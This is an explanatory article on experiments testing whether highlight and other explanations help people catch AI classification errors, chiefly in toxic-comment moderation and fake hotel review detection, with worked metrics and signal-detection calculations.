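# How much explanation people need to detect AI classification errors

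## What an AI explanation shows and how error detection is tested

An AI classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a comment or a photograph, to one of a fixed set of categories. Classifiers flag abusive posts, sort fake reviews from genuine ones and label images. They all sometimes assign the wrong category, which is called a misclassification. Developers often attach an explanation to a prediction, hoping that people who can see what influenced it will notice when it is wrong. Researchers can test by experiment whether people do notice, and whether a long explanation helps them more than a few highlighted words or no explanation.

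Suppose someone leaves this comment on the discussion page of an online encyclopedia:

> Read the page before you edit it, you idiot. Only a moron deletes sources.

A toxicity classifier labels the comment toxic, which is correct. A highlight explanation marks the words that influenced this prediction, and there are two sensible places to stop marking. A minimal explanation shows only enough evidence to support the prediction, and "you idiot" is enough. A comprehensive explanation is meant to show all the evidence, so it marks "you idiot" and "moron". (A free-text explanation would put the reasons in a sentence, for instance that the writer insults another editor twice.)

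The choice hardly matters here, because the prediction is right and anyone can see why. It matters more when the reviewer has reason to doubt the prediction. If "you idiot" had been in quotation marks because the writer was complaining about somebody else's insult, a reviewer who saw only those words highlighted might decide that the classifier had mistaken a quotation for an attack, and overturn a prediction that "moron" still justifies. The comprehensive highlight helps prevent this mistake by marking "moron" too. It also gives the reviewer more to read, which is trivial in a comment of two sentences but may not be in a long document.

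Classifiers of this kind compute a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) worked with an image classifier that looked for trains, among other things. It gave the label "train" to a photograph with no train in it, possibly because some edges near the bottom looked like rails. This mistake is a false positive, while missing a train that is in the picture is a false negative. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives. A prediction can still be wrong when its score is well above the threshold.

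There are several ways to choose which words to highlight. The crudest takes a simple classifier that has learned one weight per word and highlights the words with the highest weights, whatever their context. Perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP repeatedly change or delete parts of the input and estimate each word's influence from how the score changes. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the score would respond to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Some models have one part that selects a piece of the text and another that makes the prediction from that piece alone.

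Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, used a model that selects words first. The model tends to mark nothing when the toxicity score is low, as is the case with many toxicity highlights. Reviewers therefore have some marked words to examine when they check a false positive, but a false negative usually has none, so they have to find the missed insult unaided.

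### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The difference between enough evidence and all the evidence can be put into numbers. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of datasets for comparing explanation methods, proposed two measures. Sufficiency is the drop in the score when the classifier receives only the marked words. Comprehensiveness is the drop when it receives everything except the marked words. If *p* stands for the score of the category that the classifier chose for the whole comment, then:

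sufficiency = *p*(whole comment) − *p*(marked words only)

comprehensiveness = *p*(whole comment) − *p*(comment without the marked words)

Suppose the opening comment has a toxicity score of 0.96. The scores in the table are also invented, but they follow the pattern you would expect from a classifier that reacts to both insults.

| Marked words | Score, marked words only | Score, marked words removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
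|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you idiot" | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 − 0.94 = 0.02 | 0.96 − 0.92 = 0.04 |
| "you idiot" and "moron" | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01 | 0.96 − 0.07 = 0.89 |

A low sufficiency value is good. Both highlights have good sufficiency, since either one keeps the score near 0.96, but their comprehensiveness differs greatly. Removing only "you idiot" leaves "moron" in place, so the classifier is almost as confident as before, while removing both leaves little offensive text and lowers its confidence much more. Comprehensiveness is negative when removing the highlighted words raises the score, in which case those words were probably not the reason for the prediction.

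Real classifiers produce less extreme figures. DeYoung and colleagues tested highlights of five sizes on movie reviews, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and averaged the results. LIME's highlights had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for randomly chosen words.

A case similar to the invented one appears in real data. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) describe an angry Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the second of which the human annotator missed. The highlight scored 1.0 for sufficiency (they reverse the scale, so 1 is the best possible value) and 0.001 for comprehensiveness. Their other examples show why such scores shouldn't be taken at face value. A friendly comment with nothing highlighted got a sufficiency of 0.971 because the classifier predicts "no attack" even when it receives no text.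 The scores also depend on the classifier. In five of six datasets, the same human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model they tried, than for much simpler models.

Both measures quantify how a model's output changes when words are added or removed. Their calculation involves no people, and a good value is not evidence that a reviewer would catch more mistakes.

Whether more accurate explanations help people understand a model has to be tested separately. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 participants line charts with highlighted stretches and had them predict how a simulated AI would classify each chart. Because the researchers had designed the AI's rule, they could set exactly how much the highlight overlapped with the part of the chart that decided the classification: 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants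 predicted worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but there was no further difference between 70% and 55%. The comparison of 85% with 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did well above chance. An explanation method can apparently become a fair amount more or less accurate about the model without changing how well users predict the model's classifications.

### Ways of testing people

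Error detection means recognising that a particular AI prediction is wrong. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers usually compare people who see the prediction and the explanation with people who see only the prediction, known as the prediction-only condition. The participants' tasks vary a good deal, and not all of them measure error detection. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 studies with human participants and found three targets: knowing the correct category, knowing what the model will output, and knowing when the model is wrong.

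The most direct way to test error detection is to ask people whether a prediction is correct. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did this with a chatbot's answers to hard science and mathematics problems, and paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgement. Yes-or-no judgements are easy to score, but they don't show whether the participant could have supplied the right answer. The question also prompts people to look for mistakes, which ordinary work may not do.

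What a test of error detection measures depends on how the question is worded and what else is on the screen. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing explanations of image classifiers, used two versions. In the first, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence in it. This version is useful for measuring how persuasive an explanation is, even when the prediction is wrong. In the second, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation and with the category names hidden, and picked the correct one. A persuasive explanation is not enough here, because participants compare it with three others. But a moderator or a doctor seldom has four explained predictions to choose from, so success at this task would not show whether they could reject a single wrong prediction.

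Final-decision tests are closer to how people use AI in practice. Participants see the item and the AI's prediction, then give their own answer, as in the toxicity experiment by Carton, Mei and Resnick. Accepting a wrong prediction is called overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is called underreliance. These tests can also reveal complementary performance, where the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. With two categories, the final answer shows whether the person caught the error, because rejecting a wrong "toxic" label leaves only the correct "acceptable". With more categories, a person can rightly reject the prediction and still choose another wrong answer.

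Participants may also give a correct final answer because they already knew it, not because of the AI. Many researchers therefore use a two-step procedure in which people answer alone, then see the prediction and can change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of reliance on AI, 20 of which used such a procedure. When someone starts with the right answer and then sees a wrong prediction, switching to it shows that the AI did harm, while keeping the original answer shows that they resisted the error. Researchers cannot infer reliance when the person's first answer already matches the AI's, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. The procedure also changes the task, because people who have already committed to an answer read the prediction differently from people who see everything at once, and the prediction saves them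 no time.

Other researchers ask people to predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, did this in two ways. In forward simulation, participants predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input. Because an explanation can reveal the answer, as LIME does by displaying the predicted probability, Hase and Bansal tested people on items other than the ones they had explained. They also balanced the items the model got right against those it got wrong, so that participants couldn't score well by giving the true category and ignoring the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies counterfactual simulation to language models, to compare the reasons a model gives for its own outputs with word-importance scores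 turned into sentences.

Asking people to guess a model's output is a fair test of whether they understand the model, but a poor test of whether they notice its errors. Someone might learn that a classifier calls every dark patch on a scan a tumour, and predict its output perfectly, without knowing which patches are tumours. Chen and colleagues argue that this gap exists in principle, because people can learn about a model from an explanation derived from it, but they need some knowledge of the task to spot the model's mistakes.

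In another variant, people guess which wrong label the classifier gave. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers an image and its correct label, and told them that an algorithm had misidentified it. The workers then chose the algorithm's label from five options, some of them with the help of heatmaps of the image. The task is meant to require some insight into the algorithm, since ordinary eyesight is enough to name the correct label. It may require less insight than hoped, because the other four options were drawn at random from about a thousand labels, and in the stricter of two experiments workers without heatmaps were right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for blind guessing. Since the workers knew from the start that the algorithm had erred, the test cannot show whether they would have detected the error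 themselves.

### Catches and false alarms

In any task, the number of errors caught means little without the number of false alarms. Suppose a classifier labels 100 comments, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and a reviewer accepts or rejects each prediction. The reviewer catches an error by rejecting a wrong prediction and raises a false alarm by rejecting a correct one. Because there are only two categories, rejecting a wrong prediction also gives the correct answer.

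| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | Correct final answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Ana | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| Ben | 16 | 20 | 76 |

A reviewer who rejects every answer catches every error but is useless. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, where they discuss tests of how well employees check AI work. A score based only on errors caught would reward suspicion. Scoring by accuracy has the opposite weakness, because if 80 of the AI's answers are correct, a reviewer who accepts everything judges those 80 correctly without looking at any of them.

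Ben catches 80% of the errors and Ana catches 60%. If Ben had seen long explanations and Ana short ones, a study that reported only catches would make the long ones look better. But Ben also rejects 25% of the correct predictions, while Ana rejects 10%. Ana overrelies on the AI in 8 of the 20 cases where it is wrong and underrelies on it in 8 of the 80 where it is right. Ben overrelies in 4 cases and underrelies in 20.

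Is Ben better at spotting errors, or just quicker to reject? Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for separating these two things, gives an answer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, recommend it for studying people who supervise AI. They distinguish sensitivity, which is how well someone can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error on given evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

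*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve (50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes roughly 1). For Ana this gives 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53, and for Ben 0.84 − (−0.67) = 1.51. They are about equally good at telling right from wrong. Ben simply needs less evidence before rejecting. Which of them one would rather employ depends on the relative cost of a missed error and a needless correction.

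Experiments often include a much higher share of AI errors than the example does. In the study by Palod and colleagues, half of the answers were wrong. This makes differences between explanations easier to detect, because when the AI is nearly always right, people who accept everything do well with any explanation. But participants who see a mistake in every second item may well become more suspicious than a moderator who sees one in fifty, so catch rates from such studies do not apply directly to ordinary work.

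Groups with equal accuracy can also behave quite differently, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) stresses. In Palod and colleagues' study, for example, one group saw the chatbot's full reasoning and another saw arguments for and against its answer, and both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers and, going by the reported figures, caught only about 45% of the wrong ones. Those who saw arguments on both sides accepted 68% of the right answers and caught about 53% of the wrong ones.

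## Toxic comments: full, partial and keyword highlights

In the toxicity experiment by Carton and colleagues, some participants saw highlights on every passage that a classifier had marked as toxic, some saw only one passage highlighted, and some saw no highlights. This is the most direct test of whether comprehensive highlights help people more than minimal ones. The researchers recruited participants in August 2018, so the classifier is old, but its design still needs explaining because it determined what people saw on the screen.

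### A classifier built to mark everything

Earlier work had aimed for short highlights. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a model to select words first and then predict from them. Training penalized both wrong predictions and long selections, so the model learned to pick a short passage that was sufficient for the prediction. It learned this without examples of words picked by people.

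Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, thought this was the wrong aim for moderation. A highlight that marks only one of two insults gives the moderator part of the case against the comment, which makes the whole comment harder to judge. If the site also shows the highlight to the commenter to explain why it removed the comment, they may reasonably conclude that the unmarked insult was fine.

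Their model therefore has three networks. A selector marks some of the words in the comment. A predictor receives only the marked words and outputs a score between 0 and 1. An adversary predicts the score from only the unmarked words. If the adversary predicts a high score, the selector has left some of the evidence unmarked, and training penalises it.

The selector's total loss for a comment is the sum of four parts. Here *y* is the share of human raters who saw a personal attack in the comment, *f* is the predictor's score, *f*₂ is the adversary's score, and the λs are weights the researchers choose.

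| Part of the cost | Formula | What makes it large |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | [*f*(marked words) − *y*]² | The marked words give the wrong score |
| Length | λ₁ × number of marked words | A long highlight |
| Fragmentation | λ₁λ₂ × number of switches between marked and unmarked | Scattered words instead of whole phrases |
| Leftover evidence | λ₃ × [*f*₂(unmarked words) − *f*₂(no words)]² | Signs of an attack outside the highlight |

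Lei and colleagues had already used every part except the one for leftover evidence. The comment about the "idiot" and the "moron" can show what that part adds, using the weights that Carton and colleagues settled on (λ₁ = 0.0015, λ₂ = 2, λ₃ = 1) and some invented scores. If the selector has marked only "you idiot" and the predictor outputs 0.94 where the correct value is 0.96, the prediction error is 0.02² = 0.0004. Marking "moron" as well would add a penalty of 0.0075 (0.0015 for the extra word and 0.006 for two extra switches) and reduce the prediction error by at most 0.0004. A selector without an adversary should therefore stop at "you idiot".

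When the adversary is added, it receives the rest of the comment, including "moron", and predicts 0.90, compared with 0.05 for an empty text. The penalty for the leftover evidence is the square of the difference, 0.85² = 0.72. Marking "moron" as well removes most of that penalty and adds only 0.0075, so the selector learns to mark both insults.

The adversary could have used the gaps in the text to predict toxicity, because a gap shows that the selector found something there. To prevent this, Carton and colleagues gave half the comments in each training batch the gaps of another comment, so that very toxic comments got the gaps of harmless ones and vice versa. They also fixed the predictor's score for an empty highlight at 0.05. Otherwise the score would start at about 0.5, which is too high for a comment in which the model found nothing toxic.

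To check the highlights, the researchers had 40 students mark the personal attacks in 1,089 comments. The model marked 49% of the students' words without the adversary and 58% with it. In both cases, the students had also marked 48% of the words that the model marked, and classification accuracy was 95%.

The adversary helped, though less than the theory would suggest, because the model already marked more than necessary without it. When Carton and colleagues removed one passage at a time from highlights with several passages, 65% of the removals lowered the cost. The other 35% raised it so much that marking too much was the better policy overall. For the experiment with people, they made minimal highlights by cutting down comprehensive ones, so the two differ only in how much they mark.

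### Three kinds of highlight and six groups

In the experiment, the full highlight was everything the selector had marked. If the selector had marked several separate passages, the partial highlight kept only the one that gave the most accurate score on its own. Otherwise, the two highlights were the same.

The keyword highlight used the crude method of giving each word a single weight. The weights came from a separate classifier, so the marked words didn't necessarily reflect the reasons for the prediction shown. In the 2018 tests, a similar word list covered only 12% of the words that the students had marked, but it highlighted at least part of 70% of the attacks, compared with 87% for the full model. A list like this could work quite well for someone who only needs to know where to look.

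The researchers assigned 80 people to each of six groups. One group saw neither the model's prediction nor highlights, one saw only the prediction, one saw only full highlights, and one saw both. The other two groups saw the prediction with either partial or keyword highlights. The experiment used 96 comments, split into two sets of 48, and each person judged one set. The comments came from a collection of more than 100,000 labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) published with *Ex Machina*.

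Participants guessed how many other people would find a comment toxic, rather than giving their own opinion. They chose between a small minority (under 25%), a minority (25% to 50%), a majority (50% to 75%) and a large majority (over 75%). Asking about other people's views gives the question a correct answer, even though toxicity is a matter of opinion. The four options also make the task harder than a yes-or-no judgement, which leaves more room for an explanation to help. Participants earned five cents for every correct guess, and the instructions warned them that the model was not entirely reliable.

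That was an understatement, because the model's accuracy on the comments in each set was exactly 50%. On an ordinary sample it chose the right one of the four bands 86% of the time, which would have given participants few errors to catch. Carton and colleagues therefore deliberately picked harder cases, taking 12 comments from each band for each set, 6 that the model had classified correctly and 6 that it had not.

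They also wanted to rule out improvement through blind trust. When a model performs worse than its users, an explanation can only help by showing them when to disagree with it.

### Why the model's accuracy fell from 50% to 37.5%

Picking comments on which the model and the label disagree will include some whose label is wrong. The old labels came from as few as ten raters per comment. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic, the share in a group of ten will typically be off by about 15 percentage points, which is often enough to put the comment in the wrong band. Carton and colleagues therefore had 54 new workers rate each comment, which reduces the typical error to about 7 points. The new raters also came from the same pool of Mechanical Turk workers as the people in the main experiment, whereas the old ones came from another platform, CrowdFlower.

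The model was right on 36 of the 96 comments (37.5%) when measured against the new labels, down from 48. Its accuracy fell because the new labels created more mismatches than they removed.

Random noise in the old labels is probably not the whole explanation, because it would tend to produce errors in both directions. The researchers chose the sample so that the model would rate 24 comments too low and 24 too high. Under the new labels, the figures work out to 38 too low and 22 too high, so the entire increase was in comments that the model underrated. The new raters evidently found these comments more toxic than the old raters had, and the model had learned from the old raters' labels.

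### What happened to accuracy, errors and time

In the table below, a false negative is an answer in too low a band, and a false positive is an answer in too high a band. Both are given as percentages of all judgements, so the two rates and accuracy add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

| Participants saw | Accuracy | Agreement with model | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
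|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Full highlights, no prediction | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 51.9% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 53.1% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |
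| (Model alone) | 37.5% | 100% | 39.6% | 22.9% | – |

Highlights made no detectable difference to accuracy. The four groups that saw the prediction were within a percentage point of each other, and full highlights did no better than partial ones or highlights based on a crude list of rude words. There was also no complementary performance. The group that worked without any help was the most accurate, although its lead was not statistically significant.

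Showing people the model's prediction raised their agreement with the model from 43.2% to 53.5%, which improved their answers where the model was right and made them worse where it was wrong. Explanations are supposed to help people tell these two cases apart, but these explanations did not.

Full highlights probably did not help people catch more errors, although the table does not measure this directly, since someone could reject the model's band and then choose another wrong one. Agreement was the same with and without full highlights, so people can only have rejected more wrong predictions if they also accepted more correct ones. Accepting more correct predictions would have raised their accuracy, which did not rise, unless they also corrected fewer of the model's errors. It is possible that people caught more errors but corrected fewer of them, but it seems unlikely.

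Full highlights did change the kind of mistake people made. Among those who saw no prediction, full highlights raised false negatives from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered false positives from 17.9% to 13.3%. Both changes were statistically significant. For a person judging 48 comments, this is nearly four more comments rated too low and about two fewer rated too high. Among people who saw a prediction, adding full highlights moved both rates in the same directions, but by less, and the differences were not significant.

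Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the marked words and neglected the rest of the comment, which sometimes contained toxicity the model had missed. Their breakdown of agreement fits this explanation. With highlights, participants became somewhat more willing to dispute a "toxic" prediction, where they had marked words to inspect, and less willing to dispute a "nontoxic" one, where they had none. The lower ratings could also come from a general shift in response bias. A few marked words in a long comment may make it look mild, however carefully someone reads the rest. The experiment can't really separate the two explanations because it did not track what people read.

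Highlights clearly saved time. People who saw only the prediction took 11.87 seconds per comment, 1.7 seconds longer than people who saw neither prediction nor highlights, presumably because they had to reconcile the model's opinion with their own. Full highlights reduced this to 9.95 seconds, saving about a minute and a half over 48 comments. The saving remained when the researchers removed 22 participants with unusually low accuracy.

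Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) found much the same in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, an earlier and larger set of experiments without AI predictions. They gave crowd workers scientific abstracts and product reviews to classify, and controlled the quality of the highlights. Good highlights did not significantly raise accuracy over no highlights, and bad ones could lower it. In one demanding version of the task, mostly good highlights cut the median decision time from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. Workers whose highlights were always useless decided faster than workers who got useful ones a third of the time, perhaps because the first group learned to ignore the highlights. If so, highlights that are usually right could be more dangerous for errors of omission, because they give people a good reason to stop reading.

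Highlights do not seem to save time in every case. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had 95 people judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, with labels from GPT-4. Adding highlights to the label had no significant effect on accuracy or overreliance, as in the toxicity study. But participants took 11 to 13 seconds per item with highlights, compared with 6 to 7 with the label alone. The label alone had not slowed them down, so the highlights gave them more to look at without removing any delay.

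### How large a difference the study could have found

Carton and colleagues chose a sample size that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in accuracy. This implies a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points on each comparison between two groups. Their null result is therefore decent evidence that highlights from this model do not raise average accuracy by 5 points, but it provides little evidence on whether they raise it by 1 or 2.

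For the comparison between full and partial highlights, the situation is a good deal worse than these figures suggest. The model predicted "nontoxic" for about half of the comments, and these had little or no highlighting in any version. Among the remaining comments, full and partial highlights are identical whenever the model marked only one passage. The two groups were therefore looking at exactly the same thing most of the time, and every comment of this kind pulls the average difference towards zero:

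average difference = share of comments with different highlights × gain on those comments

The best available evidence on how many comments had different highlights is Carton and colleagues' 2018 work, where 29% of the comments with a personal attack contained more than one. Each participant in the experiment saw 48 comments, 24 of them with highlights, and at that rate about 7 of the 24 would have more than one marked passage. An average difference of 5 points amounts to 2.4 extra correct answers out of 48, all of which would have to come from those 7 comments. Accuracy on them would have to rise by about 34 points, from roughly 52% to 86%, which is too much to expect from marking a second insult.

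The 29% is a rough guide, because it counts attacks that students marked, while the experiment depended on passages that the model marked. The true share could well be higher, because the model tended to mark too much and might split one long insult into two passages. The table shows how the required gain depends on this share.

| Highlighted comments with several marked passages | Comments (of 48) on which full and partial differ | Gain needed on those comments for an average of 5 points |
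|---|---|---|
| 29% | 7 | 34 points |
| 60% | 14 | 17 points |
| 100% | 24 | 10 points |

Even in the most favourable case, the gain has to be twice the study's nominal target. If full highlights raised accuracy by 10 points on the 7 comments where they differ from partial ones, the average difference would be about 1.5 points. A study of this size would detect that difference about one time in eight. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 950 people per group instead of 80.

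The experiment could therefore hardly have shown that comprehensive highlights work, even if they do. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose comments that would distinguish the versions, and suggest that future studies may have to. The obvious design would use only comments with at least two marked passages, including some where the passages point to different verdicts. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) varied the length of highlights directly, on film reviews. People who saw the shortest highlights, 10% of the text, guessed the model's label correctly 61% of the time, no better than the 63% for people who saw randomly chosen words. The study did not test whether people could detect the model's errors.

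The same arithmetic does not directly apply to the comparison between full highlights and none, because a comment without marked words means something different to each group. Someone who has seen highlights on other comments will probably take their absence as a sign that this one is harmless, while someone in the prediction-only group has no such cue. Full highlights may therefore have helped on the marked half of the comments and hurt on the unmarked half. A gain of 4 points on one half and a loss of 4 on the other would produce the flat average in the table. The changes in agreement make some cancellation plausible. If it occurred, highlights could be worth showing to moderators on flagged comments but useless as reassurance about the rest.

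### Sparse and diffuse highlights in 2026

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, examined whether highlights from a newer classifier would be more useful. They trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on 20,000 comments from news sites to detect toxicity. They compared SHAP with Integrated Gradients, a gradient method that adds up how the score responds to each word as the input changes step by step from a blank text to the real one.

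The classifier labeled 94% of 4,000 test comments correctly, but it was much less reliable at identifying toxic ones. It flagged 314 comments as toxic, and 118 of those flags (38%) were wrong. It also missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments (38%). These mistakes left many errors for a human reviewer to catch.

The two methods produced rather different highlights. SHAP concentrated on a few words. This looks sensible when the comment contains a plain insult, and in a false positive it can expose the error by showing that the classifier reacted to a single loaded word or political term. One example is a sarcastic comment about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". A moderator who saw one political word highlighted in a comment like this might well suspect a mistake, but might also take the word as proof that the comment is offensive.

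Integrated Gradients spreads the attribution over many more words. Dhara and Sheth consider it better at capturing context in long comments but harder to read, and their own example is hard to read. For a comment that the classifier correctly called nontoxic with 99.7% confidence, the most influential words included "away", "war", "to" and "http", which would probably be of little use to a moderator. They describe the attributions for false negatives as weak and diffuse, so these highlights would probably not help much with missed toxicity either.

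Sparse and diffuse highlights don't correspond exactly to minimal and comprehensive ones. A diffuse highlight can put a little colour on everything and still fail to single out the second insult. Dhara and Sheth also tested no people. They selected example comments and interpreted the highlights themselves, and they printed different comments for SHAP than for Integrated Gradients. Their work helps show how the classifier fails, but not whether either kind of highlight would help a moderator notice those failures.

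There is a more basic reason to doubt that better highlights would have changed the result of the 2020 experiment. Carton and colleagues suggest that people didn't need help finding the rude words. Most people can spot "moron" by themselves, but they struggle to predict how many others will mind it, and highlights don't show that.

In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) gave people information they were likely to lack. The 232 participants judged the toxicity of conversations between people and chatbots. They started from the verdict of one demographic group of raters and had to match the majority of all raters. A language model trained for the task supplied short notes on relevant features that the initial verdict did not reflect. Accuracy was 60.9% with these notes and 49.8% without them. Predictions from another model, trained to give the answer directly, did not help (48.2%).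 The initial verdicts came from humans, so the study did not test whether people can catch a classifier's errors, and it had no comparison group with ordinary highlights. Still, the gain of 11 points is more than twice what Carton and colleagues had set out to detect, and the notes were chosen to add to the initial verdict rather than to mark the evidence behind it, as highlights do.

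## Fake hotel reviews: from no help to highlights and labels

In the toxicity experiment, the model was less accurate than the people it advised. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied the opposite case, a task that people can barely do and a model does well. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some saw only the review, and others got different amounts of help, up to a predicted label with a statement that the model was 87% accurate.

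The 1,600 reviews covered 20 hotels in Chicago. Half came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and Mechanical Turk workers wrote the other half about imagined stays. The fraud is somewhat artificial, but with this method researchers know which reviews are fake.

### How the classifier chose the words

Lai and Tan used a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier even for 2019. It gives each word a single weight and ignores word order. Training sets the weights to separate fake reviews from genuine ones by as wide a margin as possible. The model then labels a new review by adding up the weights of its words and checking whether the total is positive or negative. They trained it on 80% of the reviews, and it correctly labelled 87% of the other 320.

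A model might classify the review "My husband loved Chicago. The bathroom was small." by adding up a weight for each word, with positive weights pointing to a fake review. If it has learned +0.9 for "Chicago", +0.5 for "my", +0.4 for "husband", −0.6 for "small", −0.4 for "bathroom" and zero for the rest, the total is +0.8 and it predicts that the review is fake. These numbers are invented, but their signs follow real patterns. Lai, Liu and Tan explain in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) that people who imagine a stay tend to name the city rather than specific places, while genuine reviews say more about the layout of the room.

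To make the highlights, Lai and Tan took the ten words in each review with the largest weights, whether positive or negative. One version marked all ten in the same colour, while the other, a heatmap, used darker blue for larger weights. In the example, both versions would mark "Chicago" and "small", although their weights have opposite signs.

Lai and Tan deliberately highlighted words without showing whether each one was a sign of a fake or a genuine review. They wanted to test explanations without the prediction, which a reader could guess after seeing seven words marked as signs of a fake and three as signs of a genuine review. But this means readers can't tell what a highlighted word is evidence for. Toxicity highlights don't have this problem, because a marked insult can only be evidence for "toxic".

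### Accuracy with each kind of help

The study had nine groups of 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. Participants first practised on three reviews and saw the correct answers. They earned five cents per review and two more for each correct judgement. One form of help was a pair of similar reviews from the training data, with labels showing that one was genuine and the other fake.

| Participants saw | Accuracy |
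|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| Similar examples, ten highlighted words or heatmap, without a label (three groups) | Slightly above 51.1%, below 61.9% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and similar examples | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and statement of 87% accuracy | 74.6% |
| (Model alone) | 87.0% |

The ninth group saw the label with a heatmap of randomly chosen words.

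Explanations helped little without a label. Both kinds of highlight produced a statistically significant gain over the review alone, but the examples did not, and the heatmap did not significantly outperform plain highlights. Even this small gain may have come from the practice round, where one fake review had "my" highlighted many times. A participant reported looking for the same pattern afterwards. People shown the examples also took longer, averaging 14.4 minutes compared with 8.3 for those shown the label and the accuracy statement.

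When people see a label, explanations seem to help a lot. Adding the heatmap raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, about twice the difference the toxicity experiment was designed to detect.

### More trust, fewer errors caught

The trouble is that the model was far better than the participants, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. Suppose someone follows the label in a share *t* of cases, chosen at random, and rejects it in the rest. They are right when they follow a correct label or reject a wrong one:

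accuracy = 0.87*t* + 0.13(1 − *t*) = 0.13 + 0.74*t*

This person cannot tell good predictions from bad ones, yet their accuracy rises 7.4 points for every 10-point increase in how often they follow the label. Following it 66% of the time gives about 62% accuracy, the same as the label-only group. Following it 80% of the time gives about 72%, close to the heatmap group's result. A person who always accepts the label scores 87% and catches no errors.

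Did the heatmap group do anything more than this? Lai and Tan report that its members followed 78.7% of all predictions. Together with their accuracy, this is enough to work out how they treated right and wrong ones. If *c* is the share of correct predictions they followed and *w* the share of wrong ones, then:

predictions followed: 0.87*c* + 0.13*w* = 0.787

accuracy: 0.87*c* + 0.13(1 − *w*) = 0.725

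The solution is *c* ≈ 0.79 and *w* ≈ 0.74. People who saw the heatmap followed about 79% of the correct predictions and 74% of the wrong ones. In other words, they caught roughly a quarter of the errors and raised false alarms on a fifth of the correct predictions, which gives a *d′* of about 0.2. (The invented reviewers Ana and Ben scored about 1.5.)

The same reasoning gives a limit for the label-only group. Lai and Tan found that all five groups with a label followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, although the difference was significant only for the groups with the accuracy statement and the random heatmap. Since the label-only group's accuracy was 61.9%, it cannot have followed more than about 66% of the wrong predictions. It therefore caught at least 34% of the errors, compared with about 26% for the heatmap group. In every 100 reviews, the heatmap led people to accept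 at least 11 more correct predictions and catch about one fewer error. The size of the difference in errors caught is uncertain because each group made only about 208 judgements on wrong predictions, but there is no sign that the heatmap improved error detection.

People who saw the random heatmap followed 73.4% of the predictions, significantly more than people who saw only the label, who followed at most 66%. Meaningless highlights therefore produced more than half of the increase in trust that the real ones did. The real heatmap's extra 5 points suggest that people took some information from the weights, but most of the effect seems to come from seeing any explanation at all.

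Stating the model's accuracy had a similar effect. In another experiment, Lai and Tan kept the predictions the same but told people that the model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Even people told 50%, a rate at which the labels are worthless, judged reviews more accurately than people given no figure. Trust fell by about 10% when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant 5 correct predictions out of 10, so some participants had probably not understood what the percentage meant.

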